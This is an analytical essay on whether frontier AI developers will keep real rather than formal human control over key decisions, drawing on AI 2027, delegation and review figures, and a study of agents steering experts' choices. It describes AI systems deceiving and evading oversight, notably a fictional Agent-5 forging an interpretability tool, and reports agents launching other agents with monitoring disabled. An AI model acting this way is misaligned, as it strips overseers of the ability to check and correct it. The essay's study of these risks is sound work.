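# Arguments that frontier AI developers will keep real human control over key decisions

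## The deference scenario and the five objections to it

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its staff make thousands of choices a day, and most of these do little harm if they are wrong. The key decisions are the few with severe or hard-to-reverse effects: starting a large training run, deploying a model (to the public or only inside the company), pausing, setting the direction of research, and loosening the oversight of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), people still make the key decisions, though AI agents now do much of the work that leads up to them.

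In the deference scenario, which some forecasters expect, a developer's leaders keep their titles, hold their meetings and sign the documents, but in practice follow what their AI systems recommend, without anyone announcing the change. Skeptics doubt that things would get that far, for five reasons: the law holds executives to account, companies pay for the damage they cause, large organizations change slowly, an AI company depends on its reputation, and people who have fought their way to the top of a company do not give up control of it. The dispute is about who controls the company from within, a narrower question than how governments should regulate AI.

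### Formal and real authority

Suppose a mechanic phones a car's owner to say that the brake discs need replacing, and the owner agrees. She has formal authority, the recognized right to make the decision, and could have refused. But she can't see the discs, wouldn't recognize a worn one, and needs the car by five. The mechanic therefore has real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. The owner could regain some of that control by getting a second garage's opinion or spending an afternoon learning about brakes. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model of firms around the distinction between formal and real authority in 1997.

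The written policy of one frontier developer, Microsoft, sets out the same arrangement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades AI companies' safety policies, quotes Microsoft's rule for deploying a model. Executive officers receive assessments of the model's capabilities and a recommendation to deploy, which argues that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates then make the final decision. The quoted rule does not require a person to write the recommendation. It gives the officers formal authority, but their real authority depends on matters it leaves open, such as whether they have any other source of information and how long they have to think.

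A high approval rate does not by itself show that real authority has moved. A committee that approves 98 proposals out of 100 may have read every one and found them good. Rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without forming one's own judgment of it, looks the same from outside as careful approval until a bad proposal arrives.

### How leaders come to approve nearly everything

The scenario unfolds through small changes, each of which looks sensible at the time. AI systems first write the code and run the experiments. Since they then have the most information about the results, they also draft the options leaders choose from. Soon there is more material than any person can read, so AI systems sort and summarize it, and leaders see only what the systems pass on. In the end leaders approve nearly everything, because they have no independent grounds for refusing and every refusal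 causes delay.

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in April 2025, tells this as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, with its Chinese rival DeepCent close behind. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which write and test code on their own and report experimental results up the chain of command. Research would slow by half without people, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up and need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. Over the next few months Agent-3 also begins to advise on strategy, including how to allocate resources and handle the government. Staff are wary of deferring to it at first, but become less wary as it builds a good record on short-term decisions.

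That step assumes that executives will trust an AI on questions where nobody learns for years whether its advice was sound, based on its record on quick, checkable ones. In the story, Agent-3 makes this somewhat harder because it tends to tell people what they want to hear, so it is less useful on decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, which include most key decisions.

By September the company has Agent-4, with 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed, and the staff can barely follow its research. The scenario compares their position to that of OpenBrain's board of directors, which oversees the company in roughly the way the staff now oversee the AIs. A board can dismiss the managers, but it relies mostly on them for information about the company. Agent-4 also controls much of the day-to-day operation and handles the company's cybersecurity. The scenario assumes here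 that the AIs work so much faster than the staff that the staff could not keep up however diligent they were.

People do make one more contested decision. Tests turn up signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the safety team asks to shelve it. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press. In October, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials hears both sides, knowing that DeepCent is only two months behind. It votes 6–4, and the story has two endings, one for each outcome of the vote. The committee members have real authority here because they have evidence that came from someone other than Agent-4 and they could vote either way.

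In the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee votes to carry on, it never gets such evidence again. By November the company has Agent-5, a successor that Agent-4 secretly designed to serve Agent-4's own ends. Agent-5 knows what kind of evidence would make the committee stop the project and prevents any from appearing. It builds a fake tool for reading models' thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are benign. By mid-2028 it "still needs permission to make high-level decisions", and the authorities almost always give it. The story's strongest assumptions are that the AI is hostile to the company, is far better than any person at office politics, and has a large part in designing the monitoring meant to catch it. A note adds a milder assumption, that some people refuse to use Agent-5 and rivals who do use it outperform them.

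The slowdown ending does not depend on most of this. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. By February 2028 the chief executive consults a later model, Safer-3, on most of his decisions. People cannot fully read its reasoning, but its safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe to use, is good enough that researchers let it design its successor. Copies of Safer-3 write reports in advance on the hundred questions that leaders seem most likely to ask. When leaders want a way to proceed with China, Safer-3 sets out several strategies, and the President consults his advisers and the committee and picks one. Nobody has lied to him, but Safer-3 chose the options. Two months later, AI systems have written most of the safety case and most of the tests for the next model. Some staff beg for more time but do not get it.

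In a note added in July 2025, the forecasters moved their median date back by a year and a half, though they kept 2027 as a serious possibility. The order of the steps does not depend on the year. The race may also be closer than it was in the story. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors that trail it by only one month.

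### Losing control without a betrayal

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how whole societies, rather than a single company, could lose control without any AI betraying anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought, which gives them an ongoing incentive to provide for people. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove that incentive. Deliberate steering would then weaken too, because people would have less to bargain with.

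Their argument about firms applies to a frontier developer with little change. AI systems can be expected to make faster and eventually better decisions about investment and resources, so a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that does not, possibly until it can no longer compete. Firms also stop paying to develop human skill in tasks they expect to automate. Inside a developer, that would leave fewer people each year who could tell a bad research plan from a good one, and a reviewer without that skill has only formal authority.

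This argument rests on incentives, not on measurements of what oversight costs a firm. If the cost is small, so is the pressure. The argument still matters for the objections because catching AI systems in lies would not stop leaders from losing control this way. An honest adviser that is usually right can leave a leader with about as little real control as a deceitful one can, and is less likely to raise alarm.

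### The five objections

Skeptics have published a developed defense of the argument from inertia. They mostly make the other four objections as remarks, so stating those in their strongest form takes some reconstruction.

**Legal accountability.** When a deployment does serious harm, courts and regulators look for whoever approved it, and that person has to answer for the decision herself. An executive who knows this will want to understand what she signs, and will stall or refuse when she cannot. This objection targets the last step of the scenario, approval without judgment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every organization should say who can stop a frontier system, and which named person or body owned the decision if a deployment went ahead despite a serious warning and caused harm. Its model is a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket.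 But the paper calls for accountability without predicting that companies will preserve it, and that prediction seems to have no developed published defense. The objection also requires executives to have their own information about the system, as flight controllers have their own instruments.

**Liability.** A developer whose model causes a disaster may face claims larger than it can pay, and insurers who foresee this may raise their prices or refuse coverage. The developer then has a financial reason to pay for checks that don't run through its own AI, such as outside testers or staff whose job is to find fault with a recommendation, even if it cares nothing for human control. These checks would block the filtering step because they give leaders information that the AI hasn't sorted for them. In conversation, people usually just say that no company would let a machine make decisions it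 could be sued over. Legal scholars have written a good deal about how liability should shape the conduct of AI developers, but no one seems to have published a worked-out defense of the claim that it will keep people in charge of key decisions.

**Organizational inertia.** The main defender of this objection is Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organizations. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which takes time however capable the model is. He also separates tasks by how serious errors would be, and finds that agents do worse where errors are more serious. Wrong key decisions are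 among the most serious errors, so on this view leaders would delegate key decisions last. The early steps, from doing the work to drafting the options, would still happen, but over decades. When Cotra describes people who are "CEOs on paper" because every competitor lets AI decide, Narayanan answers that "we're definitely headed for that world" and that he is not sure it is a safety risk. Cotra worries that AI companies will first apply their systems almost entirely to their own research, so that the change takes a few years and outsiders see little of it. Narayanan agrees that evidence of AI systems rapidly gaining broad deference inside those companies would substantially change his views.

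**Reputation.** A frontier developer depends on customers who give it their data, governments that give it contracts, and researchers who could work elsewhere. If it came out that an AI had in effect approved the release of a dangerous model, the company would lose standing with all of them, even if the model had done no harm. Leaders who expect exposure therefore keep control of the decisions that outsiders will ask about. This objection disputes the step from filtered information to routine approval, especially after a warning sign. It too lacks a developed published defense, although *AI 2027* gives reputation a larger role than most skeptics do. In that scenario, a leaked memo causes an outcry, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The two endings differ by two committee votes. In the slowdown ending, public pressure is one of two reasons for the committee's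 vote, along with the members' own fear of the AI. In the other ending, the same outcry leads to a committee and some quick fixes.

The **personal power** objection is meant to block the final step of the scenario. It holds that leaders will take an AI's advice but will arrange the company so that nothing important happens without them. People who rise to the top of a frontier developer generally want to run it, and they are well placed to notice when an AI's influence grows at the expense of their own. This motive doesn't depend on courts, insurers or the press, so it operates in secret as well as in public, and it should get stronger as the stakes rise. People often raise the objection in arguments about AI-run companies, generally in a sentence or two, but there seems to be no full published defense of it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, rival chief executives bargain to preserve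 their power. The enlarged committee must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behavior, and its members can read one another's exchanges with the models, so that none of them can plot in private with an AI's help. Yet in the same ending, the chief executive takes most of his decisions to Safer-3. He and his colleagues guard their power against each other, and they see good advice as a way to keep it.

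### The test of robustness

All five forces exist. Executives fear prosecution, for example, and companies change slowly. But a force counts against the deference scenario only if it passes a two-part test.

The first part is whether the force acts on real authority. It does if it makes leaders more likely to refuse a bad proposal, for instance because they get information that the AI did not select and have the competence and time to use it. A rule that an executive must sign is not enough on its own, since the executive can follow the AI's recommendation every time.

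The second part is whether an objection keeps its force under fast capability growth and race conditions. At the pace that *AI 2027* imagines for September 2027, a company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a month-long review ends about four years behind the research. Under race conditions, a company that delegates less to AI expects to lose ground to a rival that delegates more. Every human check then sets the company back, most seriously when the rival is a month away. An objection is robust if it still protects real, not just formal, human authority in both situations. One that holds only in calmer conditions may delay the scenario without preventing it.

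## Organizational inertia: what Anthropic and OpenAI had delegated by late 2026

Inertia is the easiest of the five objections to test with numbers, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research is done by AI agents. An inert organization keeps working the old way after a better one becomes available. If frontier developers are inert, people should still be doing most of the research and making the key decisions there well after agents became good enough to take over part of both.

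### Why organizations change slowly

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained why successful organizations tend to be rigid. Customers, investors and courts favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Organizations do this by repeating their routines, and the better they repeat them, the harder the routines are to change. Hannan and Freeman expected the most resistance to changes in an organization's core, which includes its goals, its main technology and its form of authority (who may decide what). A company that reorganizes its core loses routines that worked, and for a while its risk of failure is like a new company's. Handing key decisions to AI would change the form of authority, so on this theory a developer would resist it for much longer than a new coding tool.

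The theory offers skeptics only limited support, though. Hannan and Freeman considered an organization inert when it reorganizes more slowly than conditions around it change. They also thought that industries change mostly because rigid firms fail and differently organized firms replace them, so an industry can change completely even if no firm in it does. They expected inertia to grow with age, but OpenAI was founded only in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

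The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case of slow change in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began to sell electricity in the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through overhead shafts and belts, in a building designed around the shafts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved a little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and engineers who could design them, and owners had little reason to scrap the old plant while it still ran.

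Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting them, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions change. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying tasks, monitoring and auditing. They also expect firms to keep these controls partly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from AI Futures Project, responds that individual professionals took up chatbots very quickly, often before their institutions had reorganized.

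The view that organizations adopt AI slowly fits the economy as a whole reasonably well. In mid-2025, two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, fewer than one in ten firms in the US Census Bureau's business survey reported using AI to produce goods or services. The share has risen since, but most firms are not close to letting AI run them.

Frontier developers, however, are very unusual firms. Their staff build the technology, so they don't have to wait for a product or learn about it from a vendor. Most of their work is already code and text on computers, and an agent can use the same code base and chat channels as a person, so no new building is needed. The causes of delay that David found are therefore mostly absent from the research work itself, and national adoption figures are a poor guide to how fast a developer will delegate it. Narayanan also said that evidence from inside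 the AI companies could change his mind.

### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic grades its work on a scale of six automation levels, from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. AL3 and AL4 matter most here. Pistillo and colleagues define AL3 ("AI collaborates") as the level where agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. They define AL4 ("AI leads") as the level where agents take a task most of the way from a high-level request to a finished result, while people supervise, make corrections and approve the output.

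Suppose an engineer wants to know why a training run has slowed down. At AL3 she splits the problem among agents, decides which clue to follow and assembles the answer. At AL4 she hands over the question and gets back a diagnosis, which she accepts or returns. She has the same formal authority in both cases, but at AL4 she no longer learns about the problem by working through it, so she learns only what is in the diagnosis unless she looks further.

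By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Scripps News reported that roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any given time. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no part that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a weakness because a model may judge its own family's contribution too generously or too harshly. If the error is consistent, a larger sample won't remove it. The shares also depend on where the boundaries between levels lie. If much of the work in February sat just below AL4, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it above that threshold. Still, only a very large error could account for the entire rise from under 1% to 26%.

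An average also may not show where the change happened. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks in every project, people direct the rest and probably know each project fairly well. If it leads every task in a quarter of the projects, those projects may run with hardly any human understanding. Anthropic's figure is consistent with either case, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report automation levels by type of task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every type of task.

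OpenAI instead measures how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. The November 2026 edition of its *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier", reports that agents working on their own complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The August spending figures below come from an earlier edition, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. Both editions value agent use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

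| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete alone | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete alone | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's agent use per day | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent use per day at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

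The spending figures are better evidence about inertia than the success rates, because they record what people chose to do. The median researcher's use of coding agents roughly quadrupled in about two months. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to live with their answers, but researchers attached to their old methods would be unlikely to give such answers.

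### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A weakness of all these figures is that the companies chose what to measure and publish. The most extensive outside check so far came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff.

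METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the change to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast.

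For now, METR's findings favor those who doubt that developers will hand over control. Researchers at Anthropic used models mainly as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions played a small part. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that such contributions would soon play a larger role. If Anthropic doubled its pace while people went on directing the work, a developer can benefit greatly from AI without handing over decisions, and the pressure to hand them over may be weaker than forecasters assume. But the finding rests partly on what staff told METR about their own work, and people who direct agents all day are not well placed to notice how much the agents influence their decisions.

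Readers have to take METR's word for much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing those details could increase the risks of acceleration.

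There is some reason to trust METR's assessments. METR accepts no payment for them, though developers give it access to their models, and it has contradicted Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One complaint was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

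### How much of the agents' work people review

If agents do more of the work, human control depends more on somebody checking it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests frontier models, often with their developers, give the fullest account of how much checking happens. They call the transfer of AI research to agents "Handoff" and divide it into three parts. Execution covers work such as writing research code and preparing training data. Review covers monitoring agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making covers direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorization, which means approving or refusing consequential steps such as a deployment. In their view, developers have handed off almost all execution and are moving quickly on review, while decision-making lags behind.

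Their figures on human review look startling. At Anthropic, AI monitors read the transcripts of agents' sessions and flag about 100,000 a week as possibly harmful. Anthropic says this is one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. AI systems then filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 a week, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and between one in a million and one in two million of the total. The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's own reporting that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions went to a person for review.

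These figures cover only safety monitoring, the search for agents that misbehave. They leave out quality checks, such as a researcher reading an agent's code before using it or deciding that a result can't be right. Pistillo and colleagues include these checks in their definition of review, but acknowledge that public data mostly concern monitoring. Anthropic clearly does a good deal of ordinary checking, because its *When AI builds itself* described human code review as the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people at Anthropic look at only one in a million of the things agents do.

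A slow check isn't necessarily thorough, though. Anthropic has warned, in the documentation for one of its models, that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Such mistakes give researchers a strong practical reason to keep reading the agents' work, but that reason gets weaker as agents improve.

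A tiny sample can also be enough if it is chosen well. Tax authorities audit few returns, and people still pay their taxes. But at Anthropic, AI monitors choose which 50 transcripts people see, so if the monitors share a blind spot with the agents, reading those 50 carefully won't reveal it. It would help to know how many problems both the monitors and the people miss. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws and counting those nobody catches, much as the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens. Apollo has run tests of this kind on AI monitors at both companies, but no one has published a test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

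Speed matters as well as coverage. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. Despite that quick response, it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which reviewers could take about two years to clear at 50 a week. That example is less persuasive, because Anthropic's reviewers don't try to read every flag in a normal week and, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, the company could assign more reviewers in an emergency.

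Apollo has a policy goal and a commercial interest in this subject, so it is not a neutral source. In its report, it asks policymakers for a federal standard that would make developers disclose how far handoff has gone. In January, Apollo Research (2026) predicted that frontier AI safety would become "a large market", which it intended to build and shape. Its definition of handoff has also broadened. In Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the word meant that people hand over "significant decision-making power" to AI systems. By November it also covered execution and review, where the numbers are most dramatic.

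The summary of the report by Pistillo and colleagues goes further than its evidence in two places. First, they conclude that developers are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, based on the 26% of work that Claude leads. But people still approve the results at AL4, and Pistillo and colleagues write later in the report that consequential decisions remain under human control. Second, they write that developers expect to have no people left in the loop by 2027 or 2028, and cite OpenAI's September publication. In that publication, OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision. Neither problem affects the arithmetic on review, which uses the developers' own numbers.

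### The decisions that people still make

The best evidence for skeptics is that the work closest to the key decisions has been delegated to AI the least. OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research. The first phase, "Decide", covers what to work on and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

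OpenAI based that last measurement on the volume of text, which is a poor measure of influence. A program takes thousands of lines, while a recommendation to drop one research project in favor of another fits in a sentence, so an AI adviser could have great influence over strategy and still produce almost none of the company's agent output.

The origin of ideas is a better guide to who sets direction. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers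 in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named. Several thought agents lack "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, Infobae reports.

A few interviews can't establish a trend, and researchers may well flatter themselves about where their ideas came from. Still, a recent Anthropic project offers a similar sign. Agents designed every experiment, and the company described direction-setting as the only meaningful role a person played. A skeptic can fairly point out that this role mattered most. But someone who chooses a question and takes no part in the experiments has less to go on when she chooses the next one.

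Humans still formally authorize consequential decisions at both companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, that took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's 2024 account of its safety practices. Between them, these documents leave such decisions to senior people such as the chief executive, the chief scientist, a Responsible Scaling Officer (the Anthropic executive in charge of the policy) and the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. The committee can delay a model's release until safety concerns are resolved. It relies on management's briefings about the safety tests, so its real authority depends on who prepares those briefings and what information they use.

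A non-delegable decision is one that a company commits to leave to people however capable its AI becomes, which goes further than naming the people who decide today. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions, if any, frontier developers treat this way. In the amended prospectus it filed on November 2, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it is considering whether to require "human review and approval of certain decisions" as its agents take on more research. It has not said which decisions.

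Anthropic may have little time left to settle calmly which decisions to reserve for people. In the same prospectus, it said that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as writing that the threshold appears to have been crossed already. Anthropic would then be choosing while already relying heavily on agents, and each decision it reserved would slow it down more than it would have earlier.

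Even a clear list would bind only those who follow it. Inertia makes people slow to delegate decisions, but it doesn't stop agents from making decisions that nobody delegated to them. Loosening the oversight of agents is one such key decision, and agents at OpenAI have made it by launching other agents with monitoring switched off.

### Inertia under fast growth and competition

Hannan and Freeman's prediction about the core has held up fairly well so far. Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they write code and run experiments within months, but not who signs off on a release. This would be strong evidence against the deference scenario if that scenario required a board to appoint an AI as chief executive.

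The scenario requires much less than that. Executives' real authority over a release depends on the work done below them, where old habits changed quickly. When agents run the experiments and other agents choose which warnings people read, an executive can follow the same procedure as in 2024 and know much less about what she is approving. The theory of inertia gives no reason to expect her to notice. People don't reliably notice this kind of influence. In 86% of cases in one experiment at Anthropic, they chose the option that their AI agent secretly favored.

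Fast capability growth widens the gap even if nobody hands over anything. Suppose a committee meets every three months and spends two weeks on each major release. If METR is right that capabilities now improve twice as fast, each meeting has to cover about twice as much progress as before. To keep up the old standard of scrutiny, the committee would have to meet more often, hire more experts or slow the research down. If inertia keeps it from doing any of these, it loses real authority.

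The electrification of factories suggests that human checks will come under pressure next. Owners gained little by adding a motor to a building designed for steam, and gained a lot once they removed the shafts that had carried power from the steam engine. A developer that gives agents to researchers but keeps every human check is like the owner who only added a motor. Some tasks are much faster, but the whole process still waits on the slowest one, which is now often a person reading. Managers looking for the next big improvement will therefore look at the human checks. This could take years, as it did in the factories, but an approval step can be removed in a day by changing a setting.

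Competition adds a further difficulty. If delegating more decisions makes a developer faster, Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that less inert firms will replace the ones that hold out, and their habits will become normal. Against this, Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control in business is roughly that careless delegation produces expensive mistakes, so the cautious firm wins. That may be right while agents' work still needs substantial correction. It gets harder to defend as errors become rarer, or when they take years to show up, as they do with many key decisions.

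Inertia may also come to work against human control. It favors whatever arrangement people are used to, and at present people are used to making the final decisions themselves. But researchers who say they would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than their agents are already used to relying on AI. Once executives have relied on AI systems for a few years to prepare their options, going back would mean rebuilding skills and teams that the company had let go. The company would resist that change for the same reasons it once resisted delegating to AI.

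Inertia offers more protection outside the developers. A hospital or ministry that adopts AI slowly keeps people who understand its work, and it can refuse a product that a developer's leaders approved too readily. That limits the damage from a bad decision, but it doesn't protect against decisions that take effect inside the company, such as starting a training run or letting agents work with less oversight. The people in charge will examine those decisions closely only if they have their own reasons to, because inertia doesn't give them one.

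## Approval and decision: an experiment with researchers advised by AI agents

The five objections all assume that the person who has to approve a decision also makes it. An executive may fear prosecution, lawsuits or the loss of her own power, but these fears affect the outcome only if her approval depends on her own view of the proposal. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar assumption, that experts still make the decisions that matter after they hand work to an AI agent. The paper summarizes an experiment in which people chose their agent's favored option 86% of the time.

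### The experiment

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied judgment calls, choices where the evidence supports more than one answer and someone has to decide based on experience or assumptions. The participants were 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The other 11 chose to work without an agent.

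The analysts had a task that took about an hour. They judged whether an advisory program had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, then recommended either expanding the program or ending it. This required four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. They chose whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). They also chose how to compare the farms, whether to assess the whole cooperative or only the farms in the program, and how to weight the data.

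For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to distort the data, and to concede if the evidence clearly favored the other option. The analysts did not know that the agent had been told to favor one.

If the agent had no influence, an analyst's choice would match the coin half the time, however popular either option was. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent said. When the coin lands on yield per hectare, 80% of analysts match it, and when it lands on the other measure, 20% do, so the average match rate is 50%. An agent that presented both options evenly would also leave the rate at 50%, because the coin would not affect the choice.

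The actual rate of 86% is an average over the four choices of method. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives a range from 81% for the choice of which farms to assess to 92% for the choice of productivity measure. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report an effect of 72 percentage points, because analysts picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favored it and about 14% of the time when it didn't. If nobody chose against the agent just to be contrary, the agent's preference decided about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, analysts chose what they would have chosen anyway, and half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance.

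Analysts who had already expressed a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them.

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts who answered a questionnaire rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had those who gave it the leading role. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An executive's sincere statement that she made up her own mind is therefore weak evidence that she did. The same goes for the statements of the OpenAI researchers who credited people with most of the central ideas behind their models.

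### How the agent influenced the final recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much weaker. When it favored expanding the program, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative. In the main statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, the effect was 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this was a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the expected direction and is easier to pass. By this stage the analysts could rely on their own calculation of the program's effect, which they could compare with a threshold of 3–4% higher productivity.

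But their calculation depended on the four choices of method. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the program just from which way the agent leaned on those choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, meaning it was not among the main tests they had registered, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, the analysts resisted the agent's advice on what to recommend but largely followed its earlier advice about how to measure.

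A decision to release an AI model has a similar structure. Staff and AI agents choose which dangers to test for, how hard to try to provoke dangerous behavior, and which results count as failures. Executives then compare the resulting risk estimate with a limit in the company's policy. They can weigh the estimate carefully and still unknowingly accept every choice that went into it.

### What the experiment leaves open

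Herdagdelen and colleagues gave the analysts two defensible options every time, so those who followed the agent made no mistake, and the experiment did not test whether experts accept bad advice. TecnoAndroid objects that someone who follows a sound and persuasive argument hasn't necessarily given up her own judgment. That is a fair reason not to call the 86% a rate of rubber-stamping. But a coin flip given to the agent decided most of the choices, and this matters for the question of who controls a developer, whether the analysts found the agent convincing or just went along.

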